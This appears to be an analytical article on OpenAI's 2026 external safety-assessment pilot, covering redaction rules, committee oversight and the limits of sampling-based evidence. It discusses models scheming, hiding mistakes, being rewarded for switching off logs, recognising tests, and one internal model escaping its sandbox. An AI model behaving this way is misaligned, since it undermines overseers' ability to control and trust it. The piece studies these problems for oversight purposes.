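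Koch also argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. The promise and the firings could be consistent, since a company can welcome outside assessors and still discipline someone who bypasses the agreed channels. Whether that happened here depends on what the procedures were in the summer and what the three passed on, and OpenAI has the records that would settle it. According to Koch, OpenAI repeated its claim on X without offering further evidence.

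### Whether employees will talk to the assessors

Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals, and the way OpenAI communicated them, had made former colleagues afraid to work as they had before. They argued that if conduct that was normal last month can lead to sudden dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

Their claim about their colleagues' fear is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. They worked closely with these colleagues and may well have heard from them since. They also had an obvious interest in presenting their dismissals as harmful to the company, and they named nobody who had stopped talking. Such silence is hard to document, because people who are afraid to speak to outsiders are unlikely to tell a journalist about it.

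Even if the dismissals were fair and all three broke clear rules, their colleagues still saw Korbak, METR's main technical contact, lose his job with only a general public explanation. A cautious engineer would reasonably conclude that talking to assessors is risky.

The list of approved contacts partly addresses this. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations, and an engineer on the list now has explicit permission to discuss the assessment, so she is probably safer than Korbak was in August. Employees who aren't on the list also have a clear answer, but it discourages them from talking to the assessors.

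OpenAI could easily change that by promising in writing not to discipline anyone who tells an assessor, in good faith, about a safety problem relevant to the assessment. Apollo could help by publishing how many employees outside the list approached its team and how many of them it then spoke to. A count of zero approaches after four months could mean that staff had nothing to report or that they were afraid to come forward. If a dozen people came forward and Apollo spoke to only two, it would be much clearer that the rule was keeping staff from talking to assessors.

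## What may be published, and who sees the rest

Apollo Research plans to publish two reports on its work at OpenAI. The first covers whether training encouraged subversion, and the second covers evaluations, internal deployment and whether anyone would detect a subversive model. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, each will set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions Apollo couldn't assess. Transluce plans a report on its six-week pilot. OpenAI can ask both organisations for cuts before publication.

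### From draft to publication

Transluce describes a procedure that works roughly like this:

1. Transluce sends its report to OpenAI before release.
2. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.
3. If Transluce disagrees with a request, it can appeal by the same route as for refused access, which ends at the Safety and Security Committee. If that is insufficient, it can also raise the matter with the committee directly.
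4. Transluce publishes the report, and can say so if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.
5. The committee receives the complete findings without redactions.

The protocols in OpenAI's November announcement also provide for "responsible disclosure periods". The idea comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a product tells the manufacturer privately and gives it time to fix the flaw before publishing. OpenAI had asked for this in September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's principles for outside assessment gave companies time to fix problems before the findings were published.

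Waiting to publish makes sense if an assessor has found a way for agents to escape a sandbox, because an attacker could use it. It makes much less sense if the assessor has found that one of OpenAI's tests is poor, because nobody can exploit that in the same way.

A long wait before publication could also leave a report out of date. Security researchers often give companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Transluce's published terms don't specify a length, but if it had to wait 90 days after finishing in mid-January, its report would appear in mid-April, by which time OpenAI might have replaced the models it describes.

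### What OpenAI can remove

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable". Transluce's published terms don't contain that rule, but they give Transluce editorial control over its report, which should have much the same effect.

The rule has a gap, because a finding can be both unfavourable and confidential. Suppose Apollo discovered that a particular reward signal had led a model to hide its mistakes. The design of that signal might be a real trade secret, so OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove it without breaking the rule. Apollo could still publish its conclusion that training had encouraged concealment, but readers would have to trust that conclusion without seeing how the signal worked.

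Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites a person familiar with AI companies' past dealings with assessors as saying that crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. This overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

Transluce's wording is especially broad. Almost everything an embedded assessor reads is non-public, so OpenAI could object to publishing nearly any piece of evidence. A better test would be whether publication would cause a specific harm, such as helping a competitor train a model.

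OpenAI can also influence a report without redacting anything. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) describes how METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face incident after receiving OpenAI's comments. They also said they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions, apart from exclusions they had identified.

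Comments like these can improve a report, and METR and Redwood were right to disclose the changes. But readers can't tell a softened sentence from one the assessors originally wrote that way, whereas assessors can mark a redaction. Assessors could guard against this by giving the Safety and Security Committee their first draft along with the final version.

### Reporting their own conditions

Both organisations can tell readers about the limits on their work, including any access OpenAI refuses Transluce and any attestation it refuses Apollo. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

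Apollo is already speaking publicly about its conditions. By 4 December, less than three weeks after the announcement, EconoTimes had reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment. If Apollo could describe its conditions only in its final reports, readers might not have heard about this until spring. But OpenAI disputes the complaint, and readers can't easily tell who is right without seeing the agreement. Publishing the agreement, with any sensitive passages removed, would help a great deal.

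How useful a statement about redactions is depends on how specific it is, as an invented example shows.

In a hypothetical example, Transluce finds 20 deceptive replies from a released model. OpenAI's own test caught only 6 of them, because its grader checks only the final answer, not the chain of thought. OpenAI asks Transluce to remove the numbers and the description of the grader.

| Version | What the public reads |
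|---|---|
| Nothing removed | OpenAI's test caught 6 of the 20 deceptive replies we found. Its grader reads only the final answer. |
| Redacted, with no statement | OpenAI's test caught some of the deceptive replies we found. |
| Redacted, with a statement | OpenAI's test caught some of the deceptive replies we found. At OpenAI's request, we removed the numbers and our explanation of the misses. They make the test look considerably worse. |

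Someone who read only the redacted sentence might assume the test caught most of the deception. The statement corrects that impression, though readers still can't tell whether the test caught 6 replies or 9. A vaguer statement, such as "OpenAI requested some redactions", would be almost useless because readers wouldn't know which way to adjust their view.

### Results on internal-only models

Transluce has also agreed not to publish results related to internal-only models, even though OpenAI is giving it access to at least one.

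This fits badly with the pilot's focus on training and internal use, because outsiders can't test for themselves a model that staff are using before release or that OpenAI never plans to release.

The restriction could also make the published results misleading. Suppose one of OpenAI's deception tests works well on a released model but fails on a newer internal one, which has learned to recognise the test. Transluce could publish the first result but not the second, so readers would think the test was sound. It might be able to say that a restriction had affected its conclusions, but saying that the test had worked less well on the internal model would arguably be reporting a result about an internal-only model.

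OpenAI has some good reasons for the restriction. Results on an unreleased model could show competitors what it can do and attackers where it is weak. Transluce is also assessing OpenAI's tests more than its models, and it can use a released model to demonstrate many faults in a test.

But OpenAI has allowed outsiders to publish findings about internal models before. METR and Redwood described in detail the behavior of the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. The terms of METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which also covered internal models, let the companies protect particular secrets without barring publication of every result.

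Delaying publication would be a reasonable compromise. OpenAI could let Transluce publish results on an internal model once the company releases it, or after a fixed period if it never does. Without the fixed period, results on research prototypes would stay secret indefinitely.

Apollo's terms seem better on this point. The terms Mowshowitz quotes do not ban publishing results from internal models, although OpenAI can still ask for redactions. One claim Apollo will test is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. The public may therefore learn more about OpenAI's internal models from Apollo's second report than from anything Transluce can publish.

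Question 9 of the checklist for judging an embedded assessment is whether assessors can publish their conclusions without the company's consent. For Transluce, the answer is "partly", because a whole subject is off limits.

### How independent the Safety and Security Committee is

The committee will receive everything that Transluce can't publish, including its results on internal-only models. This is a safeguard because an executive who persuaded Transluce to redact an embarrassing passage would know that the committee would still read it.

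Transluce calls the committee independent, and it is reasonably independent of OpenAI's management. Altman was a member when OpenAI set it up in May 2024, but he left that September. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Under OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, the committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee can stop the release of a model, and its chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's.

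The committee is less independent of OpenAI as a whole. At the time of the restructuring, Altman was on the Foundation's board, and nearly all of the Foundation's directors were also directors of the company. The Foundation also held about 26% of the company's shares, so a report that damaged OpenAI would probably cost the Foundation money. The committee is therefore not a neutral arbitrator between OpenAI and an assessor, though it may still act on a serious finding.

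Transluce can escalate past OpenAI's executives and tell the public what they refused, so it gets a "yes" on question 10, which covers both. But its published terms don't require the committee to reply, give reasons or tell the public anything. If the committee read an alarming result about an internal model and decided to do nothing, outsiders probably wouldn't find out.

The committee could partly fix this by publishing a short statement on whether each redacted report fairly represents the full one. That wouldn't reveal any secrets, and it would give readers a second opinion from people who had seen all the evidence.

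### What has changed since 2025

The sample terms OpenAI published in November 2025 required the assessor to submit any publication for "review and approval in writing". OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

The confidentiality clauses covered OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs, and anything the assessor created or discovered by using them. They also covered the terms of the agreement, so an assessor could have breached the agreement by complaining about it publicly.

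| | Sample terms, 2025 | Pilot terms, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a report | OpenAI had to approve it in writing | Transluce has editorial control, subject to redactions and the ban on internal-only results | Much better |
| Unfavourable findings | No stated protection | OpenAI can't ask Apollo to redact a finding simply for being unfavourable | Better |
| Conditions of the work | Terms of the agreement were confidential | Apollo and Transluce can describe their conditions | Much better |
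| Confidential evidence | Needed OpenAI's permission | OpenAI can request its removal | Slightly better |
| Results on unreleased models | Confidential unless OpenAI gave permission | Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | No better for Transluce |
| Unredacted findings | No stated right to send them to the board | The Safety and Security Committee receives Transluce's | Better |

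Assessors' right to describe the conditions they work under is probably the biggest improvement. It lets them warn readers when a reassuring report rests on thin evidence, which they couldn't do if they had to keep those conditions secret.

The old terms were not all strict, though. One sample clause already let the researchers it covered publish results from publicly available versions of OpenAI's technology, in noncommercial work, without the company's approval. OpenAI also approved some substantial reports under the old system, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo's on the o1 model.

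The restriction on internal-only models may be tighter than before. The 2025 terms let OpenAI grant exceptions in writing. They also defined a non-public model as one OpenAI had not released by the proposed publication date, so results could become publishable once the model came out. Transluce mentions neither an exception nor a change on release. Another sample clause ended confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but Transluce's published terms give no expiry date for redactions.

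### Whether OpenAI has a veto

OpenAI doesn't seem to have the power to stop Apollo's or Transluce's reports as a whole, although some coverage has said it holds a "veto" over the assessors' findings. It can't block a report because it dislikes the conclusions. It did have the power to stop publications outright under the clause requiring its written approval.

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what assessors could publish, because they were worried about trade secrets. Yet OpenAI had said in September that assessors should have "editorial independence". One of the two people also said the measures under discussion included having company employees observe the assessors as they worked. Transluce's published terms don't include this.

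According to Radar Digital's summary of the Reuters investigation, both companies were still pressing for strict editorial restrictions on 5 October. OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports. It said its practice was to remove confidential information and let assessors say publicly when the changes were substantial. The November terms mostly fit that description, but they don't show who was right about October, since OpenAI could have softened its position after the story appeared.

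OpenAI's power over individual facts is less clear. EconoTimes wrote that OpenAI "may remove" confidential information from Apollo's report, but Apollo wrote that OpenAI "may request" its redaction. The difference matters only if Apollo can refuse. Transluce's published terms don't cover what happens if Transluce refuses a redaction and the Safety and Security Committee sides with OpenAI. Nobody outside OpenAI and its Foundation hears the appeal, so Transluce would probably have to accept the redaction. It could then tell readers how the redaction had affected its conclusions.

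"Veto" is a fair description of OpenAI's control over publication of Transluce's results on internal-only models. If Transluce discovered that an internal model was sabotaging its successor's training, it could report this to OpenAI and the committee, but it couldn't tell the public unless OpenAI changed the agreement.

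## What an assessment of limited scope can establish

Even if OpenAI asked for no redactions, Apollo could draw firm conclusions in its two reports only about the models and records its team had examined. This is a particular problem for one of the four claims about subversion that Apollo is testing, because that claim covers everything OpenAI's models have done in internal use.

Safety researchers were working on such claims well before the pilot. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) sketched how a developer could build a safety case that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through scheming. The pilot's four claims come from Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published about six weeks before OpenAI announced the pilot. Apollo argued that a developer must be able to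 make all four claims confidently to keep building frontier models safely.

| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it | What OpenAI announced for Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Scores from across the run in which subversion did no better than honest work | Tasks on which subversion regularly scored better | Selected checkpoints, relevant training data, intervention records |
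| Strong tests do not elicit it | Many varied attempts to provoke it, including some the model can't recognise as tests | One test that reliably provokes it | Selected models, test results, compute for Apollo's own tests |
| Models have not attempted it in internal use | Full logs of staff use, searched by a method known to catch it | One genuine attempt | Monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged |
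| The reasoning behind it would be detectable | Known cases, including subtle ones, that monitors catch | Subversion that leaves no trace in the model's reasoning | Monitoring systems, intervention records |

The last column lists what OpenAI promised for Apollo's first stage, which covers training. Apollo will examine tests, internal use and detection later, so its access to evidence on those is less certain.

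One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. If Apollo found a single rollout in which a model secretly disabled a monitor while working for OpenAI's staff, the claim about internal use would be false, even if every other rollout was clean. Finding no such rollout proves much less, because the model might have disabled a monitor in one that Apollo didn't read.

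### Whether training rewarded subversion

Suppose a model attempts a programming task 16 times in a reinforcement learning run. In 4 attempts it secretly switches off a slow logging tool, finishes sooner and scores 0.9, while the 12 honest attempts score 0.7. Training will push the model towards switching off the logs, although nobody meant to reward that. To show that training encouraged subversion, Apollo would need to find a pattern like this one, because a single rewarded case might only be a grader's mistake.

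Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) explains that no single kind of record is enough to settle the question. Tests on intermediate checkpoints can reveal a tendency that appears halfway through training and later stops being visible. But these tests use the assessor's own tasks, so they can't show that the model behaved this way in real training and got a high score for it. Apollo needs the rollouts and their scores to show that. It also needs to know what OpenAI did with bad rollouts, because a low score trains the model to avoid the behaviour, while discarding the rollout doesn't.

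The intervention records also show what OpenAI did after it discovered the faulty grader. It might have fixed the grader and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, or it might have kept training the same model and added examples of good behaviour. The final model could look equally well behaved either way, but without the restart it might have kept the bad habit and learned to show it less.

OpenAI promised Apollo some of each kind of record, so the pilot can test this claim better than it can test the other three. The result will still depend on whether the "relevant" training data include the scores and how much of the run they cover.

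### Whether strong tests elicit it

OpenAI words this claim more weakly in its announcement than Apollo Research did in October. Apollo wrote that strong tests should suggest the model "does not have a propensity for subversion". OpenAI's wording, as quoted by Mowshowitz, is that the tests "do not elicit subversion". A model that recognised every test and behaved well in all of them would satisfy OpenAI's version and could still be dangerous.

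A model may also realise it is being tested without writing this in its chain of thought. To deal with this, Apollo Research asked in May for white-box access, meaning access to the computations inside a model, so that researchers could suppress the internal signs of suspicion and see whether the model behaved worse. OpenAI's list for Apollo doesn't include white-box access. Goodfire already studies the internals of OpenAI's models, so letting Apollo use Goodfire's measurements would be an obvious improvement.

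Apollo can at least run its own tests, which is valuable because a company's tests mostly cover problems its staff have thought of. OpenAI learned this from its long-running model, whose failures first appeared in internal use.

### Whether models have attempted it in internal use

That long-running model may already be a counterexample, because it broke out of its sandbox, which was a control mechanism, to post results on a public website. But it did little to hide what it had done, and it was probably trying to finish its task rather than to weaken OpenAI's control.

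In October, Apollo asked whether models "ever attempt to subvert" the mechanisms that align and control them, and this episode may or may not count, depending on the definition. If it does, the claim is already false for OpenAI as a whole, and Apollo can test it only for particular models or dates. Apollo should publish a precise definition before it examines the records, so that nobody can accuse it of choosing one to fit the result.

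To support the claim, Apollo would need logs of how staff used the models, including the sessions that no monitor flagged. OpenAI's list includes the flagged behaviour but doesn't mention the unflagged sessions. Flagged cases are a good place to look for a counterexample, but they can't show that nothing happened, because they exclude any attempt the monitors missed.

### Whether the reasoning would be detected

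Since Apollo can't wait for a real case, it could test this claim by instructing a model to subvert a control, running OpenAI's monitors on the transcripts and counting how many cases they catch. A high count would support the claim, although a model that subverts a control on instruction may be easier to catch than one that does so unprompted.

The wording also changed from Apollo's October claim that subversive reasoning "would be detected" to the announcement's claim that it "would be detectable". The difference matters because a readable chain of thought gives no protection if nobody is monitoring it, which was roughly the situation in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo should report both whether subversive reasoning could be detected and whether it would be.

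Apollo Research also worries about developers responding to alarming reasoning by training the model on nicer-looking examples. Each round of training may be sensible, but after enough of them the model may have learned to write acceptable reasoning whatever it is doing. The intervention records should show how often OpenAI did this. Apollo concedes that nobody yet knows how much of this training is too much, so even with complete records, people could disagree about whether OpenAI had done too much.

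### How much a clean sample proves

In an example with invented numbers, a reinforcement learning run contains 10 million rollouts. Assessors read 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and find no subversion.

If a share p of all the rollouts contains subversion, the chance of drawing 3,000 clean ones is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/3,000, or 0.1% (the "rule of three"), so 0.1% is the 95% upper bound on the true rate. In a run of 10 million rollouts, the true number of cases might well be zero, but a clean sample of 3,000 can't rule out any number up to about 10,000.

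This assumes that the reviewers recognise every case they read. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles to 0.2%, or 20,000 cases. The table shows how likely the sample is to reveal at least one case.

| Cases in the run | Reviewers recognise every case | Reviewers recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 78% |
| 20,000 | 99.8% | 95% |

A sample of this size is likely to find common behaviour but miss rare behaviour. How much that matters depends on the claim. A hundred rewarded cases among 10 million rollouts might have little effect on what the model learns, though they could matter if they all came from one kind of task. But a hundred attempts at subversion in internal use would be alarming, and a sample of 3,000 sessions from a log of 10 million would have a 97% chance of missing them all.

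Reading more rollouts helps, but showing that something never happened requires reading nearly all of them. If a run of 10 million rollouts contained a single case, the assessors would have to read 9.5 million to have a 95% chance of finding it. If they recognised only half of the cases they read, they could read all 10 million and still have a 50% chance of missing it.

AI reviewers could make reading on that scale practical. To protect trade secrets, Apollo has proposed that the assessor write instructions for an AI grader. The developer would then run the grader over its data and return the scores. Apollo expects assessors would still need some of the raw data to improve their instructions.

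An AI reviewer could check the whole run, and the main uncertainty would then be how many of the cases it recognises. Assessors could estimate this by hiding known cases among the rollouts and counting how many the reviewer finds. But the estimate would be too high if real cases were subtler than the planted ones.

### Who draws the sample

The calculation works only if every rollout in the run had the same chance of selection. If OpenAI chose the 3,000 rollouts, the 0.1% bound would be invalid. The company could, for example, supply rollouts only from the last week of the run, after repairing a grader that had rewarded subversion in the first week.

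This could happen even if the company is honest. An engineer who picks the rollouts "relevant" to subversion will naturally pick those where she expects it, such as tasks that involve monitors or permissions. If the model has learned to hide mistakes in ordinary spreadsheet work, the assessors may not see any of the rollouts where it does so.

METR seems best placed to support a bound like the one in the illustration, because its access includes "sampling" checkpoints and rollouts from its chosen run. That suggests it can draw its own random sample, although OpenAI still has to agree to the terms. Apollo will get "selected" models and "relevant" data, and Transluce will review "select" evaluations. Their assessments can still produce counterexamples, but they can't support such a bound unless the assessors know what OpenAI left out.

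A bound on the rate of subversion in one run also doesn't apply to other runs. If METR could show that fewer than 0.1% of rollouts in OpenAI's largest run contained subversion, that would not bound the rate in the runs that produced July's research prototype. Those runs had different tasks and graders, and OpenAI may have supervised them differently.

### The December dispute over Apollo's scope

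In early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed publicly about how much of this evidence Apollo would see. Faisal and EconoTimes both reported a complaint by Apollo's Alex Meinke that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". Both accounts are second-hand, and neither specifies which part of training he meant.

Mark Chen's reply for OpenAI was about the "initial access" it intended to give, so the two statements may conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI may have offered Apollo one part of one run to begin with, while Apollo saw no firm commitment to anything more. In that case, they disagree only about what access Apollo will get later.

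Nightingale, the safety group whose founder had already criticised the pilot, sided with Apollo. In a memo that Faisal quotes, it said the access was less than OpenAI had announced and "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". EconoTimes reported a slightly milder claim, that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

If Meinke's description is accurate, Nightingale is right about most of what Apollo set out to test. Apollo could refute the claim about training with a single counterexample from one part of one run. But finding no counterexample there couldn't support the claim for the rest of the run, let alone for other models. Training records also can't show what models did when OpenAI's staff used them. Apollo could still test the model and OpenAI's monitors, but any conclusions would apply only to that model.

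When Axios asked about the dispute, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company had "walked the walk" on safety, which doesn't address what Apollo can examine. OpenAI has a good reason to settle the matter because, as Faisal points out, it has argued against government-led oversight partly by saying that companies can host outside assessors instead.

If the talks leave Apollo with a narrow scope, it could narrow its claims to match. For example, it could honestly report, "We found no sign that this part of this run rewarded subversion." Publishing a verdict on all four claims with the limits in an appendix would mislead readers, because most would remember only the verdict.

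### The case for a narrow scope

OpenAI could fairly answer that Apollo itself had recommended starting small. In July, Apollo proposed that a developer and an assessor pick two checkpoints that are close together in training but behave very differently. The developer would share only the training data used between them. This would expose few secrets and give the assessor a specific change to explain.

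Suppose the share of rollouts in which a model reasons about its grader rises from 2% to 9% between two such checkpoints. The assessors might have 50,000 rollouts to search instead of 10 million. They could sort them by task, find that most of the increase came from one badly designed grader, and confirm this by retraining the earlier checkpoint without that grader. A team that looked superficially at the whole run might notice the increase but not find its cause.

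This method works best for faults with a single source. Apollo distinguishes these from pressure that builds up across hundreds of training environments that each reward slightly the wrong thing. An assessment of a narrow slice could easily miss that pressure, which Apollo thinks would also be harder to fix. Apollo worries that a company's own teams have an incentive to conclude that a problem has a single source, which is one reason it wants outsiders to check.

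Apollo also meant the slices to help develop methods and build trust before assessors got deeper access. OpenAI's November announcement described a more ambitious assessment, of four claims covering training, tests and internal use. A slice is a sensible way to spend the first month of that work, but it can't replace the rest.

METR's assessment is a better example of what a narrow scope can achieve, because its question is about as narrow as its access. METR doesn't have to judge the whole company, and it would set its own priorities within the run. It could draw a random sample to see what is common, then investigate the strangest rollouts. A few people could do this properly for one run in the time they would need to skim the records of ten.

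If METR found that a grader in OpenAI's largest run had rewarded subversion, OpenAI would also have to check every other run that used the same grader.
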